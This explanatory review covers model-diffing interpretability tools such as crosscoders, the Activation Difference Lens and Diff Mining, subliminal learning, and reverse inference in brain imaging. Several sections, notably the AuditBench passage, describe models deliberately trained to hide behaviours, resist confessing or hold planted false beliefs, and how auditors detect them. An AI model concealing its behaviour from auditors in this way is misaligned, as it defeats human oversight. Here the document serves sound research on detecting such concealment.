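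### A test on two identical models

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, wanted to detect these small changes. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and added a term to the objective that rewards those features for predicting the difference between the two activations:

$$\Big\lVert \left(a^{\text{fine-tuned}} - a^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{reserved}} f_j\left(d_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right) \Big\rVert^2.$$

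A tool designed to find differences might report some that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues also trained it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each reserved feature, they measured the length of one direction as a share of the two directions' combined length, which is 0.5 when both are equally long. Every share was between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features passed their checks, which included steering.

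This rules out a serious failure, but the test is fairly easy. Two identical models produce identical activations on the same text, so the first bracket in the formula is always zero. The added term is then smallest when each feature's two directions are the same, so training itself pushes the tool towards the correct answer. The method also allows training examples whose activations come from different texts. Those would make the test harder, but any differences between the activations would reflect the text.

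The lengths also don't show whether a feature's two directions point the same way. This matters for Delta-Crosscoder in particular. When Kassem and colleagues compared real base and fine-tuned models without using the fine-tuning data, the cosine similarity between a feature's two directions was typically only about 0.2. Measuring cosine similarity for the identical models would show whether the directions matched as closely as the lengths did.

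In that comparison, the share for the most extreme feature was about 0.525, so one direction was about 11% longer than the other. The largest gap in the identical models was about 3%, so the real signal exceeds the null result, but not by a wide margin. On the scale used by Minder and colleagues, the feature would score about 0.55 or 0.45, well within the range they classify as shared. "Specific to fine-tuning" is therefore a much weaker description here than in their study, and the case for such a feature depends mostly on steering.

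A harder test would compare two models that differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study, such as a base model and a copy fine-tuned briefly on ordinary text. The tool would then have real differences to find, and researchers could measure how often it ranked an irrelevant one highly.

Kassem and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they counted a false positive only if a method found no feature that passed their checks, which statisticians would normally call a miss. They examined the top three features for each of ten model organisms. In most cases, only the highest-ranked feature had a systematic effect on the behaviour. By the usual definition, many of the top three were therefore false positives.

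### New features or old ones in new places

Even a feature that passes latent scaling may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the model learned during fine-tuning from an existing one that now activates on different text. The base direction is zero if the base model doesn't use the concept on the text where the chat model does, even if it uses the concept elsewhere.

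In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features. They trained autoencoders on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. Switching the base model's input from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The autoencoders therefore lost more accuracy from the change in text than from the change in model. The loss was smallest for the Qwen models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the amount of conversation in their pretraining data.

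The two models' activations might have been too similar to require new features. To check this, Galichin and colleagues selected tokens from web text whose activations in the two models had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were 13% to 17% of tokens in a typical model. On these tokens, the autoencoder's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the two models' activations, so the old dictionary captured part of the change. The features active in the two models overlapped by only 10% to 50%. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had changed which features were active without requiring new ones.

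But accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that a feature has kept its meaning. Each dictionary had 65,536 directions, and 100 of them could be active at once, so a dictionary has many ways to approximate something it has no feature for. If fine-tuning created a direction for declining medical requests, for example, the autoencoder might approximate it with existing features for apologies, medicine and negation. The reconstruction error would be small and different features would be active, as Galichin and colleagues observed.

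Their case study of refusal leaves the same question open. In Gemma 2 2B, they calculated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, then tried to rebuild it from 64 features of the base dictionary. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the original when they used the features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, and 0.34 when they used those that responded most in the base model. The two sets shared only five features. The best combination of 64 random directions would average about 0.17, so 0.51 is far better than chance. But a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only 26% of the direction's squared length, and the rest could include something new.

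Removing the rebuilt direction from the chat model cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, about the same as removing the true direction. This is good evidence that the rebuilt direction contains something the chat model uses to refuse. However, Galichin and colleagues had fitted the rebuilt direction to the true one, so its effect may come from what the two have in common, whether or not the individual features were involved in refusal before fine-tuning.

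The two positions are closer than they appear, because a crosscoder can find a feature that only the chat model uses on the text being analyzed, while the base model can still use the same direction for other purposes. To establish that a feature is new, a team would have to show that the base model doesn't use it on any text, which is hard. The team can more easily defend the claim that fine-tuning changed when a feature is active, if it measures both models with the same dictionary.

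### When a base model's dictionary stops working

Chopra used the same frozen dictionary throughout and concluded that any change in the features therefore reflected a genuine change in the model. The change does come from the model, but the autoencoder can exaggerate its size. It sets weak features to zero, so a tiny rise in a feature's underlying strength can switch it on. This could explain part of the gap Chopra found between activation similarity and feature similarity. Adding random changes to the base activations, matched in size to those from fine-tuning, would show how large a gap to expect from any disturbance.

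*Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) applies this idea to the weights of models that analyse satellite data. It replaces each fine-tuning update with a random one of the same size and scores how well the weights' main directions survive. The average score was about 0.7 after random updates but below 0.4 after real fine-tuning, so fine-tuning disturbed those directions more than the size of the updates alone would explain.

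A frozen dictionary can also miss much of what the model represents. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks a model with a frozen autoencoder dictionary that describes each activation with 32 features. It compares the active features with the original ones by dividing the number they share by the number in at least one of the sets. By the end of training, this overlap had fallen from 1 to 0.716, which means that about 27 of the 32 features were still shared. The unexplained variance rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%, which suggests that the dictionary hadn't become much worse. But more than half of the variance was unexplained from the start, and the dictionary could have missed changes there.

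A frozen autoencoder fits a model poorly after larger changes. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained language models for five generations on text written by the previous generation, and trained matching models on the same amount of real text. Compared with the matching models, the models trained on synthetic text were described steadily worse by the original autoencoder. In Gemma 2 2B, the decline was greatest in the late layer. Retraining the autoencoder for each model largely restored its accuracy. They retrained it in the same way for both groups, so retraining alone is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

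Accurate reconstruction did not restore the usefulness of individual features. In Pythia-160M, probes that could read the whole dictionary recovered, but probes limited to the best one, two or five features did not. The information was still there but had spread across more features. Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simpler, linear autoencoder. If $W$ contains its directions and $Q$ rotates them within the space they span, then

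$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

so the reconstruction is exactly the same. Suppose one feature has a strength of 1 and another has a strength of 0. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both have a strength of about 0.71 in size, and neither alone represents the original concept. A real sparse autoencoder has less freedom, because splitting a concept uses up more of its limited number of active features, but it can still change in this way to some extent.

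A team therefore needs to check its dictionary on each new pair of models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports that base dictionaries became much less accurate on a fine-tuned Gemma 2B but stayed within a reasonable range on a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. The team should also examine what the dictionary leaves out. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* describes detectors trained to tell whether a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The detectors did worse when given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, but they recovered much of the lost signal from the part it failed to reconstruct.

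## Traces of the training data inside the fine-tuned model

Running both models on the same text cancels the dataset effect. But a comparison can still pick up the topic of the fine-tuning data, even if the text is unrelated to it, because fine-tuning can change the model's activations on any text. For example, a model fine-tuned only on medical dialogues might shift its activations towards medicine even while it processes a weather report. The base model would not show this shift, so it is a model effect, even though it reflects the topic of a dataset.

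### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built a tool for finding such shifts without access to the fine-tuning data. Their Activation Difference Lens runs both models on $N = 10{,}000$ web documents. At each of the first five token positions $j$, it averages the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

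$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right].$$

Differences that depend on a particular document largely average out, which leaves the shift that the documents have in common.

The researchers use a technique called Patchscope to translate this vector into words. They write a prompt that repeats arbitrary words in the pattern "word → word", replace the activation at the last position with a scaled copy of the vector, and record which tokens the model predicts next. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". They also steer the fine-tuned model with the vector, at the highest strength that keeps the text coherent, while it answers ordinary requests. The baking model produced a garbled heading for a cake recipe when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

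Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents, which are invented articles that present a false claim as fact. Six had been trained on bad advice that causes emergent misalignment, six had been trained to play a guessing game about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats. Depending on the model and the type of organism, a language model classified 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens as relevant to the fine-tuning. These figures are inflated because they come from the most revealing position, but the researchers scored their baselines the same way.

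They then gave the tokens and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second language model graded the description from 1 to 5, where a score of at least 2 meant the agent had identified the broad objective. The agent did so for 91% of the organisms, and for 82% when it had the lens but no prompts. An agent that could only prompt the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

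### What the trace is evidence of

The agent with the lens was much less successful at finding details. It earned a grade of at least 4 for only 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the prompting agent. For models trained on synthetic documents, naming the topic was enough for a 2, and higher grades required the specific false claims. The lens therefore usually revealed that a model had been trained on texts about baking, and less often that it had learned to recommend an oven temperature of 450 degrees. Training on accurate baking documents would probably leave a similar trace.

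Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant push towards cake vocabulary improves the predictions on all of them, and nothing in the training data penalises the push on other topics. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lies along the trace with the corresponding part from the base model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models they tested. Predictions on web text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, so in those models the trace had been making predictions worse outside the training topic. In the Gemma model, predictions on web text became slightly worse, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced control directions unrelated to the fine-tuning.

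The researchers also tried mixing web text into the training data, which discourages the push in unrelated contexts. Adding only 4,000 web documents to 40,000 synthetic ones weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. The planted false beliefs also became weaker in the Llama model, but much less so in the Qwen and Gemma models. If most of the trace can disappear while most of the belief remains, the two are at least partly separate.

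Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues compared a model before chat training with an organism built on its chat version, and the agent still identified the organism's narrow topic. An auditor who applies the lens to a model with a long training history might therefore learn about the narrowest recent dataset but little about the rest.

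The trace is therefore good evidence about the training data but weaker evidence about behaviour. In the two-by-two design, it appears as a model effect on general text, which is where auditors look for side effects. If the "bedside manner" feature rises slightly on weather reports, the medical team may have learned only that the model was trained on medicine.

### Reading the change from output probabilities

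Diff Mining, the method that Kocher and colleagues developed, looks for the same kind of trace without using activations. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. For a context $x$ and a token $v$, Diff Mining computes

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x),$$

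where $\ell^v$ is the token's logit. By default it uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. It lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most in each context, then ranks all tokens by how often they made these lists.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random token would appear on the list in 0.1% of contexts. In the organism with a preference for cats, "cats" appeared in 11.7%. However, the random baseline is too lenient, because several code fragments with no obvious connection to cats appeared in more than 6% of contexts. Some tokens may rise easily under any fine-tuning.

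Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with the Activation Difference Lens on baking models trained with up to two web documents for every synthetic one. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and the agent that used its tokens earned higher grades. But their version of the lens translates the vector with the model's output layer, a method Minder and colleagues had found less effective than Patchscope. Some of Diff Mining's advantage may come from that choice.

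The web text used to dilute the training data also left traces. As its share grew, Diff Mining often showed that pornographic tokens had become more likely. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contains such language, or that renewed training on web text reversed an earlier suppression. When they sorted the tokens from a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments into groups, one group consisted almost entirely of capitalised word fragments from the headings of the synthetic documents. Both results reflect real changes in the models, but neither is related to the planted beliefs.

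A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that held 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and had been trained to hide them. Reward models score a model's answers during training. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matches a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in them. But the researchers were looking at the list of beliefs when they made these matches, and tokens such as "math" and "population" could match something on many lists. Matching the same tokens to 52 invented beliefs would show how many matches to expect by chance.

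An auditor can also learn little from the tokens about the content of a belief. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, could lead an auditor to ask about code, but the belief concerned one detail of the language's syntax. The choice of text also affected which tokens ranked highest. Colour words rose to the top when the researchers switched to multilingual text, and one of the beliefs was that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour. An auditor who didn't know about that belief would have had less reason to try such text.

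### Describing differences from the answers alone

Researchers may not need to look inside two models to describe how their behaviour differs. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that use only the models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model notes the differences between each pair of answers, software groups the notes that recur, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. In the other, a third model with a sparse autoencoder processes both sets of answers, and the features that activate more often on one set become hypotheses. These features describe the text of the answers, so they can't show what happens inside the models being compared.

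Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, so the hypotheses were not scored on the examples they came from. They measured how often the described behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often it came from the model named in the hypothesis. The two methods performed about equally well on both measures, but the language model's descriptions were more abstract. For example, in a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's hypothesis was that the newer version used more tables, while the autoencoder method's was that it used more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

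High accuracy can rest on few cases. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that the model gave harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 answers, or 3.4% of the prompts.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user was a woman. They detected that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the fine-tuning but not the planted behaviour. Few of the prompts could have brought out the assumption, and even then it rarely appeared in the answers. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it, which is the best argument for using such access despite the close results elsewhere.

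### The model organism lottery

How well these tools perform may depend on how researchers built the test models, known as model organisms. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) measured this with 61 organisms based on two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each organism had one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military.

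They added the quirks to finished models by training on conversations that demonstrate the quirk, on synthetic documents, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They ran each kind of training with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods. The seventh method modified the preference data from OLMo's original training to imitate how an unwanted behaviour might arise during normal development.

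A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared at similar rates. Nearly all versions had rates within six percentage points of the version built into the original training. The researchers also excluded from their main results a group of submarine models whose ordinary answers revealed the quirk.

Detectability still varied widely. The tools were an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), steering with the average activation difference, and two ways of translating that difference into tokens. The ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the base model and the tool, but the version built into the original training was consistently among the hardest to detect with the oracle and with steering. Changing the order of the training data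 made little difference to the baking models, the only ones the researchers tested this way.

Szablewski and colleagues then trained 96 further models, the "students", on answers written by the organisms. The oracle identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the organisms but only 16.3% on the students, even though both showed it equally often. For students of organisms trained with DPO, the figure was 5.6%. They suggest that a student learns the quirk from ordinary-looking answers and so never picks up the unnatural style of the original training data. If they are right, the tools had partly been detecting that style.

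Szablewski and colleagues' results on mixing in unrelated data contradict those of Minder and colleagues. Across eight comparisons on OLMo models, mixing substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the quirk constant, whereas mixing had weakened the false beliefs in some of the earlier models. The tools also differed. Direct translation into tokens, which is closer to what Minder and colleagues did, became somewhat less successful with mixing.

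### Validating a tool on models that are easy to read

Suppose a tool can detect only the topic of the fine-tuning data. Researchers test it on a model that learned false beliefs about baking from documents on the subject. The tool returns "cake", and they conclude that it can find hidden beliefs. If the behaviour of every test model concerns the topic of its fine-tuning data, further tests on such models will not expose the mistake. The same concern applies to the tests of Delta-Crosscoder.

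The choice of model organisms can make the problem worse. Minder and colleagues chose the models with the most pronounced emergent misalignment and the only open model with a reliable preference for cats. That is reasonable for showing that a trace can exist, but a success rate measured on the strongest examples will overstate success on typical ones, much as a correlation measured in the best voxels overstates the true correlation. Easy test models also can't show which tool is better, because several tools may succeed on nearly all of them.

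Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *AuditBench* that this is a practical problem. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, using either demonstrations or synthetic documents, and then trained the models not to confess. The milder form of this second stage used only examples of good concealment, while the stricter form also penalised confessions. Averaged over all the tools it could use, an auditing agent's success rate was 51.3% on models trained with synthetic documents and the milder second stage, and 22.2% on models trained with demonstrations and the stricter one.

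Tools that use a model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group. On the models with the stricter second stage, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. A benchmark containing only the easiest group would therefore have made the tools look helpful, even though they made the agent worse on other models. Szablewski and colleagues note that *AuditBench* did not match the strength of the behaviours across training methods, so some of the difference between groups may come from weaker behaviour rather than better concealment.

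One of its successes also involves a more familiar kind of circularity. The agent discovered a model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without it. But that model was among the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools, so the result may be too favourable. None of those 12 had the stricter training against confessions, which could be another reason the tools did worse on the models that had it.

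Both groups recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways. Szablewski and colleagues add that students of models trained with DPO provide difficult test cases with little effort. Testing on varied models would expose a tool that depends on one kind of training data, but it can't guarantee that any of them resembles a model whose behaviour arose by accident.

### When the data show no sign of the trait

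An auditor could avoid these difficulties by inspecting the fine-tuning data instead of the model, but the data can mislead in the opposite way. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) followed the design of the original demonstration by Cloud and colleagues. They gave a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love cats" and had it write number sequences. After filtering out any reference to the trait, they fine-tuned a "student", the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the sequences. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often, even though its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

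Blank and colleagues measured how the instruction shifted the teacher's average activation and how fine-tuning shifted the student's. The two shifts grew more similar in direction during training. In a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1, so training on numbers in general does not explain the shift. Undoing the change along this direction removed more than half of the student's preference.

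Their explanation is that a shift towards cats also has arbitrary effects on which numbers the teacher chooses. A student that learns to imitate those choices learns the shift that produced them, including its effect on answers to questions about animals. Another model would represent cats differently, so the same shift would have different effects on the numbers it chooses, which would explain why the trait usually fails to pass between different models.

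Comparing the models can reveal a trait that isn't apparent in the dataset. Minder and colleagues tested an organism that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, from a dataset that contained only numbers. The lens returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Diff Mining also recovered the preference. The trace can't be a record of the dataset's topic, since the dataset never mentioned cats. This is a single organism, but it shows that a trace on unrelated text can sometimes reflect the trait itself.

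A behavioural test could still miss the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The preference for cats was strongest with matrices of rank 8 (a measure of their size) and the preference for eagles with rank 64. Both disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). One model trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in 12.9% when there was none. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%.

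Data attribution is a way to search the dataset without relying on its apparent topic. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour by comparing their effects on the model's parameters. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three versions. In Qwen 2.5 3B, training on only the 10% of tokens that the best version ranked highest produced the full preference for dogs, but the ranking was much less reliable for elephants. Ranking entire number sequences instead of single tokens barely worked in OLMo 3 7B, except for dogs.

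Even a reliable version would need examples of the behaviour to trace. It could help an auditor who already suspects a preference for dogs to find the cause, but it wouldn't reveal the preference. Some training also involves no teacher-written text to search. Kim and Choi (2026) showed in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a trait can pass through the scores a judge model gives to a student's answers, while the student trains only on text it wrote itself.

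## Reverse inference in brain imaging

Suppose the medical team has dealt with all these problems, and its "bedside manner" feature really is more active after training. The team still has to work out what that activity means, and so far it has only the feature's label to go by. Brain researchers face the same kind of problem when a scan shows activity in a region they didn't expect. They usually look up what earlier studies found there.

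### From an active region to a mental process

Poldrack sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. In earlier studies, region Z was active when people engaged in mental process X.
2. In this study, region Z was active while people did a certain task.
3. Therefore, people engage in process X when they do this task.

One team scanned people who could punish cheats in an economic game. Punishing them activated the dorsal striatum, a region that responds to rewards, so the team inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team found more activity in the striatum of rats when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Poldrack wrote that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, used reverse inference to explain unexpected results. Two years earlier, in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (2004), he and a colleague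 had recommended it as a source of evidence about the mind, at least for well-understood regions.

The argument is deductively invalid because it affirms the consequent, as in "when it rains there are clouds; there are clouds; so it is raining". It would be valid only if region Z were never active without process X.

Clouds are still evidence of rain, however. In Poldrack's example, it rains on 20% of days, there are clouds on 30%, and it never rains without clouds. It therefore rains on two-thirds of cloudy days. Bayes' rule gives the same kind of answer for a brain region:

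$$P(X \mid Z) = \frac{P(Z \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(Z \mid X)\,P(X) + P(Z \mid \text{not } X)\,P(\text{not } X)}.$$

Here $P(X)$ is the prior, the probability that the task engages process X before seeing the scan, and $P(X \mid Z)$ is the posterior, the probability once region Z is found to be active. An experiment designed to engage process X estimates only $P(Z \mid X)$, so it doesn't show how often the region is active without the process. Reasoning from process to region is called forward inference.

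Poldrack defines selectivity as the ratio of $P(Z \mid X)$ to $P(Z)$, the rate at which the region is active across all tasks. Its role is easier to see when Bayes' rule is written in odds:

$$\frac{P(X \mid Z)}{P(\text{not } X \mid Z)} = \frac{P(Z \mid X)}{P(Z \mid \text{not } X)} \times \frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not } X)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the Bayes factor, the number by which the activity should multiply the odds. If a region is active in 80% of working memory tasks and in 80% of all other tasks, the Bayes factor is 1, and the activity doesn't change the odds that working memory is engaged.

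### Broca's area and language

To see how much a real inference was worth, Poldrack chose a famous one, that activity in Broca's area implies language. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity inside a cube 20 mm wide in the left inferior frontal gyrus:

| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

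The region was active in 19.1% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.3. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior is 0.69. Bayesian statisticians conventionally call a factor between 1 and 3 weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 moderate, and one above 10 strong.

The prior of 0.5 is only an illustration and is probably too high, because researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes their task wasn't designed to engage. With a prior of 0.1, the posterior would be 0.20. In BrainMap, 27% of the comparisons involved language. Using that as the prior gives a posterior of 0.45, so language would be less likely than not even after activity was found in the brain's best-known language area.

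The result also depends on how precisely researchers locate the activity. With a cube 4 mm wide the Bayes factor rose to 4.5, and with one 40 mm wide it fell to 1.7. The anatomical region that researchers often equate with Broca's area is about as large as a 28 mm cube, so reporting only "activity in Broca's area" loses much of the evidence. But a small cube contains fewer reported activations, which makes its Bayes factor less certain.

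### Reading the minds of voters

In November 2007, *The New York Times* published an article on what brain scans revealed about American voters. Poldrack's slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, quote several of its claims. According to the article, pictures of the politician Fred Thompson increased activity in the inferior frontal cortex, which the article linked to empathy. It also claimed that people with a low opinion of another politician, John Edwards, reacted to his picture with disgust, as shown by activity in the insula.

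A group of cognitive neuroscientists objected in a letter to the editor on 14 November. They wrote that a brain region is typically involved in many mental states, so activity in one region can't establish what a person is feeling.

Other interpretations are easy to construct. Broca's area is part of the inferior frontal cortex, so Thompson's picture might have made people silently say his name. A later analysis of thousands of studies linked most of the front part of the insula to pain. The claim about Edwards may well be true, since people who dislike a politician plausibly find his picture unpleasant. But most of the support for it comes from knowing that they disliked him, which the researchers had learned without the scanner.

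### Three ways to improve the inference

Researchers can't change a brain region's selectivity, but they can estimate it better. Neurosynth, a database of published activations that Yarkoni, Poldrack and others introduced in 2011, does this automatically. As Calzavarini and Cevolani explain in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, its software collects the brain coordinates each article reports and the terms the article uses often. For any location and term, it compares articles that use the term with articles that don't. If the term is a fair sign of the process, this estimates both $P(Z \mid X)$ and $P(Z \mid \text{not } X)$. By December 2022, Neurosynth covered 14,371 studies and 1,334 terms, according to *Heart failure decouples the precuneus in interaction with social cognition*, which used it to check which functions the brain networks it studied served.

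Neurosynth gives every term a prior of 0.5 by default, so that rare and common terms can be compared. Its website used to call the results "reverse inference" maps but now uses the more modest name "association tests".

Decoding is a more direct approach, in which researchers train a classifier to predict from brain images what people were doing, then test it on images it hasn't seen. In *Mapping cognitive ontologies to and from the brain*, Schwartz, Thirion and Varoquaux (2013) combined 19 studies with 486 participants in total and found that two images from the same study tended to be more alike than two images of the same experimental condition. A classifier tested on new images from studies it was trained on could therefore succeed by recognising the study, and they warned that careless testing can easily produce "a study detector".

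They therefore used only labels that occurred in at least two studies, and tested each classifier on a study left out of its training. The better classifiers still beat chance but did worse on rare labels. Leaving out a whole laboratory made little difference, but most of the data came from two research groups.

Even a successful classifier trained to distinguish pain from no pain can't show whether pain explains a region's activity better than working memory does. Schwartz and colleagues also labelled their images with features of the task, such as "words", "faces" or "button press". Predicting that someone was looking at words tells us less than identifying the mental process involved. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) makes the related point that a conclusion about mental processes drawn from a single study may capture only the task.

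The remaining problem is what to call the processes. BrainMap had one category for attention and five subdivisions of language, which is coarse compared with the theories psychologists want to test. Poldrack proposed that cognitive scientists build an ontology, an agreed list of mental processes and the relations between them, as geneticists had done for gene functions. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) describe later efforts to build one with tools from biomedical informatics. A better list could improve selectivity without any new scans. If a region responds to reading, tool use and naming pictures, it looks unselective for each but may be selective for some operation that all three share. In 2005, the neuroscientists Price and Friston suggested "sensorimotor integration" as the common function of one such region.

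### Is the anterior cingulate selective for pain?

A dispute in 2015 tested what these tools could show about the function of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region near the midline of the brain. The dACC is active in studies of pain, conflict, errors, working memory and much else. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) used Neurosynth to argue that pain was the best account of its function.

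They had a stake in the answer because, in their 2003 study of social rejection, they had used activity in what they took to be this region to infer that rejection shares mechanisms with physical pain. That study also reported the 0.88 correlation that Vul and colleagues criticised.

They examined eight points along the midline of the dACC in a database of 10,903 studies. For each point, they took Neurosynth's Z-scores, which measure how strong the evidence is that activity and a term are associated at all. "Pain" passed their threshold at seven points, "conflict" at one, and "executive" and "salience" at none. Among all the psychological terms in the database, "pain" had the highest Z-score at six of the eight points.

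Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, rejected the conclusion within days in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015). He agreed that parts of the dACC are active more often in pain studies than in most others. His main objection was that a Z-score grows with the number of studies as well as with the strength of the association. He compared the argument to calling a drug the only effective treatment for depression because a 3,000-person trial of the drug gave a smaller p-value than a 100-person trial of psychotherapy.

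The ranking changed when Yarkoni used posterior probabilities, which do measure the strength of the association. At one location in the dACC, "experiencing" came first with 86%, followed by "pain" with 82% and "empathic" with 81%. At another, the top three included "happy faces". Lieberman and Eisenberger had avoided these figures because they are less reliable for terms with few studies. Yarkoni agreed that they are less reliable, but replied that the remedy is to wait for more data, not to use Z-scores, which measure something else.

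The 82% is also easy to misread, because it assumes a prior of 0.5. It corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 4.6. The same brain activity then leads to very different conclusions depending on what researchers believed beforehand:

| Prior probability of pain | Posterior after seeing the activity |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 3.5% | 14% |
| 35% | 71% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 98% |

The 3.5% is the share of Neurosynth studies that use the word "pain", according to Yarkoni's second reply, *Still not selective* (2015). A prior of 1% might suit an experiment in which people only look at pictures. Yarkoni concluded that researchers who find activity in the dACC are entitled to infer "almost nothing" about whether pain was present.

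### How the contents of the database set the answer

Using the database's own frequencies as priors creates another problem, because they depend on which subjects researchers have chosen to study in scanners. The word "motor" appears in about 18% of the studies and "pain" in 3.5%. Yarkoni found that with these priors "motor" was a far better guess than "pain" across the dACC, but it would also be the better guess for someone who hadn't seen the scan. Yarkoni acknowledged this and noted that, for all anyone knows, pain could be ten times as common in real life as in the database, which would raise its prior to 35% and its posterior to 71%.

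The choice of comparison terms also matters. Lieberman and Eisenberger replied to Yarkoni that they had meant "selective" in a weak sense, that pain is a more reliable source of dACC activity than the other terms of interest. By that definition, a region can count as selective for pain because nobody compared pain with the right alternative. In his first reply, Yarkoni likened this to asking people to choose between green, fuchsia, orange and yellow, and concluding that green is the only colour they like. When he compared pain directly with other terms, studies of pain reported dACC activity more often than studies of emotion or touch, but not detectably more often than studies of salience, fear or the control of bodily functions such as heart rate. Each comparison used only a few hundred studies, so they may have missed real differences.

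Lieberman and Eisenberger could not compare pain with hunger, thirst or breathlessness, because the database had no terms for those three states. Yet they cited separate studies in which all three activated the dACC, and used them to suggest that the region responds to threats to survival in general. Yarkoni pointed out that a region that responds to such threats in general is not selective for pain.

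Pain may also have had an advantage because researchers can reliably cause considerable pain with a device on the skin, but they often try to cause fear or disgust with pictures that barely upset people. A region equally involved in pain and emotion would then be active more often in pain studies. Yarkoni saw signs of this bias in Neurosynth, where pain outscored almost any other term over large parts of the brain, including regions with no known role in pain.

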